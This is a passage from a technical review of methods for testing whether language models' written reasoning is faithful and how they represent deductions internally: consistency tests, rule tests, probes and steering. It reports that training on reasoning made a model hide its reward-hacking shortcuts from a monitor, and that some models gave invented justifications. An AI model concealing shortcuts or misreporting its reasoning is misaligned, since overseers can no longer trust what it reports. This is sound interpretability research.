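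Reversing a question might also change which facts a model recalls. If it recalls one release date for a film when the film comes first and another when it comes second, it could reason faithfully from each date and still contradict itself. This could explain much of the result, since in 52 per cent of the median model's unfaithful pairs, the facts changed but the argument didn't. In another 18 per cent, the argument changed but the facts didn't, and differences in recall can't explain those. Arcuschin and colleagues think the changed facts are suspicious too, because the model often gave the right value for one order of the question and the wrong value for the other.

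The researchers had to remove many ambiguous questions, which lowered the range of unfaithfulness rates from 3.2–19.6 per cent in earlier versions to 0.04–13.5 per cent. They estimate that about 2 per cent of the remaining pairs are still ambiguous. That is higher than several models' unfaithfulness rates, so the lowest rates are weak evidence of which of those models is more faithful.

The test detects only inconsistency. A model that recalls both answers correctly and invents both explanations still passes, so Arcuschin and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

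### Testing a rule that the model states

A general rule that a model gives for many answers is easier to check than the steps it gives for one, because the rule can be tested on new cases. The experimenter has the model answer some items, asks what rule it used, and then writes new items on which that rule and its most likely rivals disagree. If a model reports Hahn and Chater's rule, "not red or a triangle", then a red triangle and a blue circle are good tests, because a model that actually requires both properties would reject them. A blue triangle would not distinguish the two rules, since both accept it.

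If a model's answers break the rule it stated, its statement of the rule was wrong or incomplete. If the answers agree with the rule, the rule fits them in Quine's sense but may not guide them.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) examined a related gap between defining a concept and using it. We usually trust a person who can define a haiku to recognise one, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines have five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and make the matching mistake in every poem. Tests designed for people rely on this consistency, so they are misleading if a model can define a concept correctly but apply a different rule.

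Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models' definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. Where the definition was correct, the failure rate was 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for writing an example to given requirements and 0.40 for editing one. They scaled the classification rate so that guessing gives 1, so 0.55 means that the models got about 27 per cent of the yes-or-no questions wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce a rhyme in that scheme, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme.

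A model might hold a consistent but mistaken version of a concept. To test this, researchers had models write an example or a counterexample of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether what they had written was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so these models contradicted themselves about a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which write long reasoning, scored 0.04 and 0.03. However, DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the other models at using the concepts it had defined, so its mistakes were consistent.

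Some of these failures may have little to do with rules. Rhyme depends on sound, but a model processes text. Whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias is partly a matter of opinion, even among experts. And a model can recite a definition from its training text, whereas its report of a rule it has just used should be based on what it did.

Experiments from 2026 tested that kind of report more directly. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B to do four tasks without writing any steps, then asked them to explain their answers and state the rules. In one task, the prompt contained one table matching symbols to numbers and another matching numbers to colours, and the model had to name the colour for a pair of symbols. To do this, it had to subtract one number from the other, a step the instructions never mentioned. The tables changed every time, so the model couldn't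 memorise the answers. The other tasks were sorting lists, chess puzzles and an invented board game.

Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but the models generally couldn't describe what they were doing. For chess and the board game, their explanations didn't improve as they learned to play, and the models often made up rules. GPT-OSS kept denying that it knew the rules of the board game after it had learned to play it. Letting the models reason in writing while they learned the game didn't help them state its rules either.

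The models did better with sorting, but that is weak evidence of self-knowledge. "Increasing order" is an obvious guess, and a model that can see its own sorted list can work out the rule as an outsider would. Similarly, in a version of the table task that used addition, the trained model often named the rule correctly, but it had guessed addition about as often before any training. Researchers who ask a model for its rule should therefore also ask a copy that hasn't learned the task.

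These were small models with narrow training, and the training damaged their ability to explain chess moves. Other researchers have had more success with simpler reports, such as how much weight a fine-tuned model gives each factor when it estimates a house's price.

### When training changes what a model writes

Further training can make a model's reasoning less faithful. To estimate this effect, Google analysed an existing training run in which the model's written reasoning also influenced its grade, and measured how often the model mentioned its shortcuts. A shortcut is a way of getting a good grade on a training task without doing what the task was meant to require.

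Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent at the end. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth.

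This was a small run that wasn't part of any released model. But in a comparable Google run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so training on the reasoning is the likely cause. It taught the model to leave out the incriminating words without teaching it to stop taking shortcuts. Searching the written reasoning for admissions would have suggested that the problem was shrinking.

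### Problems that need written steps

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that a model's written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, according to METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models. Gemma fits this pattern, since it depended on its written steps for arithmetic but not for easy logic.

An experimenter can estimate how much a model's answers depend on its written steps by measuring accuracy with and without them. Writing steps raised Qwen 3's accuracy from chance to above 90 per cent on Vompa and Tammet's deeper Label-Priority problems, so at least about 40 of every 100 answers depended on the model writing something. Replacing the steps with filler of the same length would show whether the model needed their content or only the extra computation. Experimenters can make the same comparison for content effects, which written reasoning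 sometimes reduces.

Even when a model needs some of its written steps to reach an answer, others may misrepresent how it got there. Arcuschin and colleagues also gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, and looked for right answers that rested on plainly invalid steps. One problem asks for which whole numbers n an equation has a solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, then claimed that after "careful examination" there were no solutions for n = 2 or above. The answer was right, but one failed example can't establish it. In a new conversation, the same model judged the step invalid. Models that write long reasoning made such invalid arguments less often than their counterparts. The models also made them on problems published after their training data ended, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.

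Whether a problem is hard enough to require written steps also depends on the model. Newer models can do longer tasks without written steps, so a problem that forces one model to rely on them may not force its successor to. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy without steps again for each new model. Outside researchers can test the steps themselves only where the developer lets them see the steps.

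## Reading intermediate conclusions from the model's hidden states

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its reasoning without relying on what it writes. They can record its hidden states while it works on a problem and check whether the intermediate conclusions needed for the answer can be read from those states. Patchscopes did this for bridge entities by having the model put a hidden state into words. Researchers more often use linear probes.

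### How a linear probe works

Take the item about Alice, where the facts are that she is tender and lonely. Forward chaining shows that she is also tame, homely, friendly and dull, but not that she is proud or messy. To find out whether a model has worked this out, a researcher can do the following:

1. Run the model on thousands of such problems. At one chosen layer, save the hidden state at each adjective.
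2. Have a logic solver label each state 1 if the adjective is derivable and 0 if it isn't. Leave out the stated facts, which need no inference.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the hidden state.
4. Test it on problems that it hasn't seen.
5. Repeat for every layer.

The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

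p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

A total of 2 gives a probability of 0.88 that the adjective is derivable, and a total of −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts w and b to minimise a penalty on large weights plus the loss that Saeed and colleagues used for uncertain rules, with the solver's label as the target. It doesn't change the language model.

Hidden states from the same question resemble each other, so a probe trained on some of them has an unfair advantage when tested on the rest. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and scoring each group with a probe trained on the other four. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a run with written reasoning into a run without it will produce the right answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, copying worked for only 17 per cent of states, so a probe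 that always predicted failure would be 83 per cent accurate. The study therefore reports the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

A probe's high accuracy on new problems shows that the hidden states contain information from which a weighted sum can predict the label. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information came from inference. In Rule-Priority problems, for instance, an adjective is more likely to be derivable if it is the conclusion of many rules, so a probe could beat chance by extracting a rough count of those rules.

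Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since the model might store its conclusions in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. A more powerful classifier could extract more, but the hidden states also contain the problem's facts and rules, so a powerful enough one could do the deduction itself.

### Watching conclusions appear across layers

Vompa and Tammet read the hidden states without training a classifier, which could have learned the task itself. Their networks already contain two lists of numbers that turn the final hidden state into scores for "provable" and "unprovable". They applied these lists to the hidden state of every symbol in the problem, at every layer, and compared the results with a logic solver's.

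Each layer arranges its information differently, so a reading method that works at one layer often fails at the next. Vompa and Tammet corrected for this with a rotation. They took a table H of hidden states at some layer and a table H* for the same symbols at the final layer, and looked for the rotation R (reflections were also allowed) that makes HR as close as possible to H*. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can't create a distinction that the hidden states lack. They calculated R from a sample of the training problems and applied it to new ones.

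On Label-Priority problems, which the networks had never seen in training, intermediate conclusions were easier to read from networks with more layers when the problems were no deeper than those in training. The measure of readability was the F1 score, which is high only if most of the statements marked provable are provable and few provable statements are missed. The networks with more layers also answered more accurately.

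This is good evidence that the networks derive more than the query. The scores at the other symbols play no direct part in the output, and the problems come from a new generator, which makes a shortcut specific to the training problems less likely. However, the same networks had learned to write out the steps of forward chaining, and the written steps and direct answers draw on the same processing of the problem. A network might mark the provable statements because they are used in writing the steps, whether or not its direct answer depends on them. Decoding the hidden states of networks trained only on direct answers would help separate the two possibilities.

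Vompa and Tammet also tested at which layer of an 8-layer network the right answer could be read from the query's hidden state. When every rule had one condition, the answer had settled in at least three quarters of cases by layer log₂ d, rounded up, where d is the proof depth (layer 3 for a depth of 6). When every rule had three conditions, this took about d layers (layer 6 for the same depth). They would expect the first pattern from a network that joins rules together and the second from one that uses forward chaining.

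An early answer can also come from a shortcut. Vompa and Tammet see signs of shortcuts in another network, which runs a single layer eight times, because its answer settled in fewer than six passes on Rule-Priority problems of depth 6. On Label-Priority problems it took at least six. We can't tell from timing alone whether a network joined rules or made a statistical guess. However, the readable intermediate conclusions are evidence against pure rule-joining, because a network that merges two rules into one doesn't need to establish the conclusion that links them.

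### Taking a small network apart

In a small enough network, researchers can trace how it finds each conclusion. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025, revised 2026), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, trained a network with two layers and about 144,000 weights on problems such as this one:

- Rules: C→D, A→B, B→C, E→F, D→E
- Query: does A→F follow?

The network had to write the chain in order (A→B, B→C, C→D, D→E, E→F) and then 1 for yes or 0 for no. It learned this almost perfectly from 3,072 examples, although the generator can produce hundreds of billions of different problems.

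Maltoni and Ferrara read its hidden states with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer and lists the words with the highest scores. They found three operations:

- To complete a rule, the first layer copies the left-hand letter of each rule to the position of its right-hand letter. When the network has written "A→", the second layer searches for the position marked with A, finds B there and writes it.
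- To start the next rule, it takes the B it has just written and searches for a rule with B on the left.
- To decide, it checks whether the last letter of the query appears at the end of any rule in the chain it has written.

On 4,096 new problems, the second layer directed an average of over 99 per cent of its attention to the expected position for each of the first two operations. This is unusually direct evidence that a network matches a case against a stated rule, much as Hahn and Chater require. The operations also formed at different times. At one point in a training run, the third operation hadn't formed yet, so the network's verdicts barely depended on the chains it wrote. It wrote every chain correctly but got only 54.7 per cent of the verdicts right.

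Without written steps, even a 6-layer network trained on 150,000 examples failed to learn the same task. It memorised the training set but did no better than guessing on new problems. A 2-layer network had learned an earlier version of the task without writing any steps, but Maltoni and Ferrara found no sign of the search operation inside it. In that version, problems with the answer "no" contained one extra letter, and the network was counting letters.

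They did find unwritten reasoning in a second task, taken from a 2024 study by Brinkmann and colleagues. The network receives the links of a tree with 16 numbered nodes in random order and must write the path from the root to a given end point. The correct first branch depends on the end point, so the network has to work out the route before writing anything. If the path is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9, the network starts from 9 and finds 5, then 2, then 8, then 4, one step per layer, and stores each at the last position of the prompt. It then writes them in reverse. For paths with more steps than the network's six layers, it seems to work out several stretches in parallel and join them near the end, though nobody has traced exactly how.

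These networks are tiny, and their input has a rigid format. Only about a fifth of the training runs on the first task succeeded within 250 passes through the data, and Maltoni and Ferrara analysed networks from successful runs. The results show that a transformer can carry out deduction by identifiable steps, but leave open whether large language models do it this way.

### A probe that may have recognised the dataset

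In large models, researchers usually have to rely on probes. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that a perfect probe score can be misleading. The researchers tested whether Qwen3-14B represents three kinds of reasoning differently, using 250 items of each kind from existing datasets.

| Kind of reasoning | Dataset | Answer options | Qwen's accuracy (%) |
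|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive: what follows from the premises | LogiQA 2.0 | 4 | 73.2 |
| Inductive: generalising from observations | ARC-Challenge, science questions | 4 | 93.6 |
| Abductive: choosing the best explanation | αNLI | 2 | 91.2 |

They trained a linear probe at each layer on the hidden state at the last word of the prompt. Probe accuracy was near chance in the early layers and reached 100 per cent at layer 32 of 40.

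But every deductive item came from LogiQA, every inductive one from ARC and every abductive one from αNLI. A probe that recognised the dataset would therefore score the same as one that recognised the type of reasoning, and a probe trained to identify the dataset also scored 100 per cent. The datasets differ in subject, style and layout. A classifier given only the number of options should get two thirds of the items right, by identifying all the αNLI items and guessing between the other two sets. Sahoo and colleagues report 33.3 per cent for such a classifier, which is no better than chance and suggests that it failed to use the number of options. When they left out αNLI, so that all the items had four options, the probe was still nearly perfect.

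Next, they used regression to predict each hidden state from the item's dataset, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the residual. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected by chance. They conclude that format explains all of the separation.

The fall doesn't support that conclusion, because it would have happened whatever the model represented. Subtracting what the dataset predicts gives the three groups of residuals the same average, namely zero. Consider a probe whose weights are all zero, so that it gives each class a probability of one third. The slope of its training loss with respect to the weights for class k is

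⅓ × (sum of all residuals) − (sum of the residuals in class k)

Both sums are zero, so no small change in the weights improves the probe. This kind of loss has only one minimum, so the best linear probe does no better than guessing. The regression method shrinks its estimates slightly, so the cancellation is not quite exact. If Qwen had a separate mechanism for deduction, the subtraction would also have removed any linear trace of it, because "deductive" and "from LogiQA" are the same label in this data.

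Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the effect of the dataset may remove genuine signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of the number of options and the response length. Their study shows that the original 100 per cent was not evidence of different kinds of reasoning, but leaves open whether such differences exist.

They also tried steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model writes. Their vector pointed from the average state for one kind of reasoning to the average for another. Any large enough disturbance might change an answer, so they compared it with 20 random vectors of the same length. On at most 15 questions that the model had previously got wrong, the targeted vector corrected 40.0 per cent and the random ones 31.7 per cent on average. Five of the 20 random vectors did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives

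p = (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) ≈ 0.286

There is no sign that the direction matters, but with so few questions the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The random vectors are still a useful control, since 40 per cent might have looked like a success without them.

Sahoo and colleagues also measured how closely the model's written answers resembled descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The best match was the intended kind 42.5 per cent of the time. They take this as a sign that the model uses largely the same strategy for all three, but comparing answers with short descriptions could miss real differences.

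### Controls for a probing study

The simplest way to guard against this problem is to draw every class from one source. In the Alice item, "dull" is derivable and "messy" isn't, but both come from the same item, so format and length are the same. Vompa and Tammet's decoding does this by comparing statements within each problem. A study of different kinds of reasoning would need new items with the same layout, vocabulary and number of options.

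Even with one source, a probe's accuracy can reflect the power of the probe rather than the quality of the representation, a 2019 warning by Hewitt and Liang that Sahoo and colleagues mention. Control labels help to measure this. The researcher gives each adjective a fixed random label, say 1 for "tame" and 0 for "dull", and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model is not expected to represent them, so a probe that predicts them on new problems must have memorised which adjective goes with which label. The probe's accuracy on the real labels is convincing only if it is clearly higher than its accuracy on the control labels. Accuracy on the training items doesn't help, because Qwen3-14B's hidden states contain 5,120 numbers each, and with only 600 training items, a linear probe can almost always fit any labels.

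A text-only baseline checks whether the hidden states reveal more than an outsider could learn from the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026), which tests whether models represent which capabilities a request calls for, compares its probes with classifiers given only the request's words or a numerical summary of its sentences. The comparison uses requests with misleading wording, on which such classifiers should do badly.

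These baselines can be hard to beat. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a Qwen3 model's long written solution to a mathematics problem would end in the right answer. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4-billion-weight and the 8-billion-weight model. A classifier using only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Subhnil and colleagues had decided before the evaluation to count a probe as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best baseline by 0.05, and these probes didn't. But the difference was larger than chance would explain, and adding the probe's score to the text features improved the prediction, so the hidden states did contribute some information.

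They also looked for the step at which a solution became unrecoverable, meaning the model almost never reached the right answer when it continued from there. Because such steps tend to come late, the baseline was a rule that always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step failed to beat this rule in all ten runs. The average of several probes did beat it in one of two versions, so the hidden states may contain some information about the step. The labels came from only 4 to 16 continuations at each point checked, and Subhnil and colleagues suspect this made them too noisy to reveal that information.

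They also compared solutions that became unrecoverable partway through with wrong solutions that stayed recoverable to the end. In the 8-billion-weight model, a probe trained on final answers gave the unrecoverable solution the higher score 76 per cent of the time. A second probe, which read the same layers but had different labels and a different design, did so only 40 per cent of the time. The hidden states support either ranking, so any single probe needs to be interpreted with caution, because its output partly reflects what the researcher trained it to find.

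For deduction, a suitable text-only baseline would use the counts of facts and rules that predict provability. Testing the probe on a second generator can also help show whether it relies on such counts, because a count that predicts the answer in one generator's problems may not do so in the other's. For example, the number of rules that conclude the query correlates with a true answer at 0.486 in Rule-Priority problems but only 0.090 in Label-Priority ones, so a probe that relied on this count would lose most of its advantage on Label-Priority problems.

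### Right inside, wrong in the answer

Probes sometimes find the right verdict in a model that gives the wrong one. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a small model that made 1,200 judgements about whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half the conclusions were valid, and a single change of meaning had made the other half invalid. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. Yet a linear probe on its 18th layer separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The probe was trained only on arguments with other logical structures, so it can't have memorised the forms in the test.

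The study also measured the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" before it chose an answer. With no probe and no training, this difference ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. For example, if "yes" led by 3 points for a typical valid conclusion and by 1 point for a typical invalid one, the model would answer "yes" to both, even though the scores distinguish them. Most of what the probe found was therefore available in the output rather than hidden, and the model failed mainly because its preference for "yes" was too strong.

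*Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) reports a similar gap in the Qwen3.5 models on logic tasks with balanced answers, where probes easily decoded the right answer but ordinary scoring of the output failed. It also considers a correction that shifts the boundary between the answers using two numbers and no labelled examples. Such a shift can't teach a model to reason, so any improvement must come from differences already present in its scores. Researchers who find a model at chance on yes-or-no deduction should therefore look at its scores before concluding that it can't do the inference or training a probe to find out.

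## Changing hidden states to see what the answer depends on

A probe can detect information in a model's hidden states, but it can't show whether the model uses that information. To find out, researchers change the hidden states while the model is running and check whether its answer changes.

### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

Suppose a hidden state consists of two numbers, and the later layers use only the second. If the first number is 4 for valid arguments and 0 for invalid ones, a probe can use it to classify every argument correctly, but changing it would never affect the answer.

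In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's hidden states and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the predictions depended on that property.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that uses the hidden states of Gemma 2 9B to predict whether a statement is true. They split those states into 16,384 simpler features and ranked them once by how closely they matched the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 to 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 per cent, and removing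 random features flipped 1 per cent.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied the Pythia models at eight stages of training. A probe could read the target variable from the hidden states almost perfectly after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage, pushing the hidden states along the probe's direction had no clearly different effect from pushing them along random directions. The largest models' answers were close to chance early in training, so the probe was probably reading a feature of the prompts rather than something the models had computed.

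### Three ways to change a hidden state

Let h be the hidden state at some layer. Steering adds a direction v to it:

h → h + αv

The number α sets how far the hidden state moves along the direction, and a negative α moves it the opposite way. If the answer changes as expected, the direction can influence the answer.

Another method keeps only a subspace, which is everything that a small set of directions can express. The number of independent directions is its rank, k. If U is a table whose k columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, then UUᵀ picks out the part of a hidden state that lies in the subspace. With μ as the average hidden state on unrelated text, the change is

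h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

Everything outside the subspace becomes average. If the model still answers correctly, the subspace was sufficient at that layer.

Removing the subspace does the reverse:

h → μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Here I is the identity, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. If the model now fails, it needed something in the subspace.

For example, suppose h is (5, 3), μ is (1, 1), and the subspace is the first coordinate. Keeping the subspace gives (5, 1), and removing it gives (1, 3).

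An intervention can fail by changing too little or too much. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore measures both completeness C (how fully the intervention changes the intended property) and selectivity S (how well it leaves other properties unchanged). The combined score is their harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S). An intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its combined score is 0.

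### Directions for "valid" and "true"

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) used steering to study why believable conclusions bias judgments of validity. They built 1,280 syllogisms, covering all 64 types, from ten sets of nested categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. Half have true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half have false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion weights judged whether each argument was valid. In a separate task, the models judged whether conclusions were true without seeing any premises.

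With A as accuracy, the content effect is

CE = ½ [(A valid, believable − A valid, unbelievable) + (A invalid, unbelievable − A invalid, believable)]

Like the SemEval measure that isolates belief, it compares arguments of equal validity. The table shows percentage accuracy for the two models the study describes in most detail.

| | Qwen2.5 32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5 32B, written reasoning | Qwen3 14B, direct answer | Qwen3 14B, written reasoning |
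|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

Written reasoning lowered the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5 and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3. (The accuracies for Qwen3 actually imply 0.018, a negligible difference.)

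To find a direction for validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average hidden state just before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average just before it answered "invalid". They found a direction for plausibility in the same way from "true" and "false". They grouped the items by the model's answers, not the correct ones. In the late layers, adding or subtracting a direction flipped nearly every answer in the task it came from.

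The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, depending on the model and whether it wrote out its reasoning, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. (Elsewhere the study gives 0.48 as the lower end.) For comparison, the study also found directions for harmless versus harmful requests and for broader versus narrower terms. Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13, so the similarity between the first two directions isn't simply a result of having two possible answers.

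Each direction could also steer the other judgment. In nine of the ten models, there was at least one layer where doing this flipped more than three quarters of the answers. This is partly because the two directions are similar. At a similarity of 0.6, adding the plausibility direction also moves the state 0.6 times as far along the validity direction. But the result does show that what the directions share can affect answers.

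Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, the content effect tended to be larger when similarity was greater. It was about 0.056 larger for each 0.1 increase in similarity, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.10. The data come from only ten models, so the size of this relationship is uncertain.

### Correcting the bias

To separate validity from plausibility, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the hidden states in each task and added the scaled difference at one layer:

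h → h + 1.5(μ_validity − μ_plausibility)

The content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072 in Qwen2.5 32B and from 0.213 to 0.043 in Qwen3 14B. Accuracy in Qwen2.5 changed little, from 81.62 to 82.21 per cent, so the correction mostly spread the errors more evenly between believable and unbelievable items. Accuracy in Qwen3 rose from 86.54 to 96.70 per cent. The study reports the same figure for Qwen3 with written reasoning, so one of the two may be a copying error. The researchers chose the layer by comparing results across layers, so these are best-case figures.

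The correction is the same for every item, so it can only bring out differences that the hidden states already contain. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* instead describes a small network that predicts a new hidden state for each syllogism, resembling the model's state for an abstract argument ("All A are B"). Across six models, average accuracy after a penalty for belief bias rose from 58.1 to 97.0. But the small network was trained on examples matched by validity, so it may have computed part of the answer itself.

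Steering along a direction can also reduce bias without making a model more logical. Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built about 16,000 syllogisms and computed a direction pointing from hidden states that led to biased errors to those that led to correct answers. For Qwen 2.5 7B, subtracting this direction worked better than adding it, and for two of the eight models no fixed strength helped when the prompt had no worked examples. Valentino and colleagues found that accuracy improves on either valid or invalid arguments, depending on whether the direction is added or subtracted. The direction therefore seems largely to affect a model's preference for one answer over the other. They got better results on the unresponsive models by choosing whether to add or subtract it separately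 for each argument.

### Belief or general approval

Written reasoning greatly reduced the content effect, but it didn't significantly change the similarity between the validity and plausibility directions. This similarity therefore can't fully explain the bias.

Both directions may partly represent approval. Answering "valid" or "true" expresses approval of what the model has read, and the researchers recorded the hidden state just before the answer, when the model may already have settled on it. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found an approval direction in Qwen2.5 14B. They derived it from the model's opinions on statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", yet it closely matched a direction for simple facts about alphabetical order. Shifting the model's hidden state along this direction also changed its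 written reasoning. For example, the model justified the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h".

But the direction for harmless requests did not resemble the one for validity, as it also should have if a single scale from bad to good explained everything. The shared part may be narrower, something like agreement with a claim.

### The smallest subspace that preserves logic

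In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) asked how little of a hidden state a model needs to judge an argument. They tested Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B on arguments with one if-then rule and one fact, and the models answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Form, given "If the desk is cool, then it is pink" | Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The desk is cool. | The desk is pink. | Yes |
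| Denying the antecedent | The desk is not cool. | The desk is not pink. | No |
| Affirming the consequent | The desk is pink. | The desk is cool. | No |
| Modus tollens | The desk is not pink. | The desk is not cool. | Yes |

Each form also has a version with a negated rule ("then it is not pink"), making eight forms in total. A program combined the eight forms with 14 ways of wording the rule, 48 sets of content, and two vocabularies, one of English words and one of pronounceable nonwords. Removing 32 faulty items left 10,720 arguments.

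Their search for a minimal viable subspace works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and a rank k.
2. Start with k directions and keep only their subspace at every word of the prompt.
3. Compare the probabilities that the altered and unaltered models give to the next word, which should be 1 for valid or 2 for invalid.
4. Adjust the directions to make those probabilities agree, and repeat for 1,600 rounds.
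5. Try other ranks and find the smallest that preserves accuracy on new arguments.

The search uses only the model's own answers, never the correct ones. It generally needed fewer directions at deeper layers. Two directions out of 4,096 were enough at layer 22 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, and one out of 3,840 was enough at layer 21 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B.

The next table gives average accuracy for the two models, as a proportion. Guessing would score 0.50.

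| Test arguments | Unaltered | Only the subspace kept | Subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| New wordings of the rule | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| Nonwords | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The researchers trained the subspaces only on English words, so the nonword results show that the subspaces don't depend on particular words or on knowledge of what those words describe.

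Removing the subspace left performance largely unchanged on factual questions, recall of word lists, multiplication and the Stroop task, in which the model must name the colour of the ink and ignore the word printed in it. It also hardly changed the model's predictions of ordinary text. When the researchers kept only the subspace, these other abilities collapsed, but the model could still do logic. The collapse is unsurprising, since one or two directions can hold very little. Removing so small a subspace destroyed the model's logic and spared its other abilities, which is stronger evidence for specialised machinery.

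### The inference or only its verdict

A subspace that only controlled whether the model writes 1 or 2 would also be necessary for the logic task. To check for this, Kean and Boix-Adsera asked the same factual questions with the answers labelled either 1 and 2 or A and B. At the middle layers described above, removing the logic subspace left accuracy on factual questions intact even with the labels 1 and 2, so the subspace did more than control which digit the model wrote. At the last layer they tested in Qwen, the subspace did only control the digit. Removing it reduced accuracy on factual questions to 0 per cent with the labels 1 and 2 but didn't affect accuracy with A and B. At the last layer they tested in Gemma, the contrast was weaker and accuracy fell in every format.

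These controls rule out the possibility that the subspace carries digits at the middle layers, but it could still carry only the verdict "valid" or "invalid". The search is biased towards such a subspace because it selects the smallest one that preserves a choice between two answers.

The logic of the task makes it possible to say more. Let a be 1 if the fact concerns the "if" part of the rule and −1 if it concerns the "then" part. Let b be 1 if the fact affirms that part and −1 if it denies it. The argument is valid exactly when

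a × b = 1

No weighted sum of a and b can separate the valid cases from the invalid ones, so a model has to combine the two features in some other way. In Qwen's two-direction subspace at layer 22, a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments, which suggests that earlier layers have already combined the features. A two-direction subspace in Gemma shows clusters for the different forms, so it may retain some of the structure behind the verdict. At rank 1, however, each word contributes only one number. Earlier layers need larger ranks, which is also consistent with an inference that uses many directions before its result is represented in only a few.

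Changing the question can help separate a model's judgment from the answer it has to give. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, fitted a classifier to hidden states from questions about whether a hypothesis follows from a premise. When they negated the question, so that "yes" meant that it doesn't follow, the classifier's AUROC was 0.504, about the same as guessing. They then compared hidden states for identical inputs under different instructions and removed from the classifier the directions that changed with the instruction, typically about eight. Its AUROC rose to 0.827. The judgment could still be read from the hidden states, but the original classifier had mixed it with information about how to answer.

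Kean and Boix-Adsera used the same instruction for every argument. Telling the model to answer 2 when an argument is valid, or asking it whether the argument is invalid, would show whether their subspace follows the model's judgment or the response it has to give. Even if the subspace follows the judgment, the test would locate the result of the inference, not necessarily the steps that produced it.

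### When the search creates the effect

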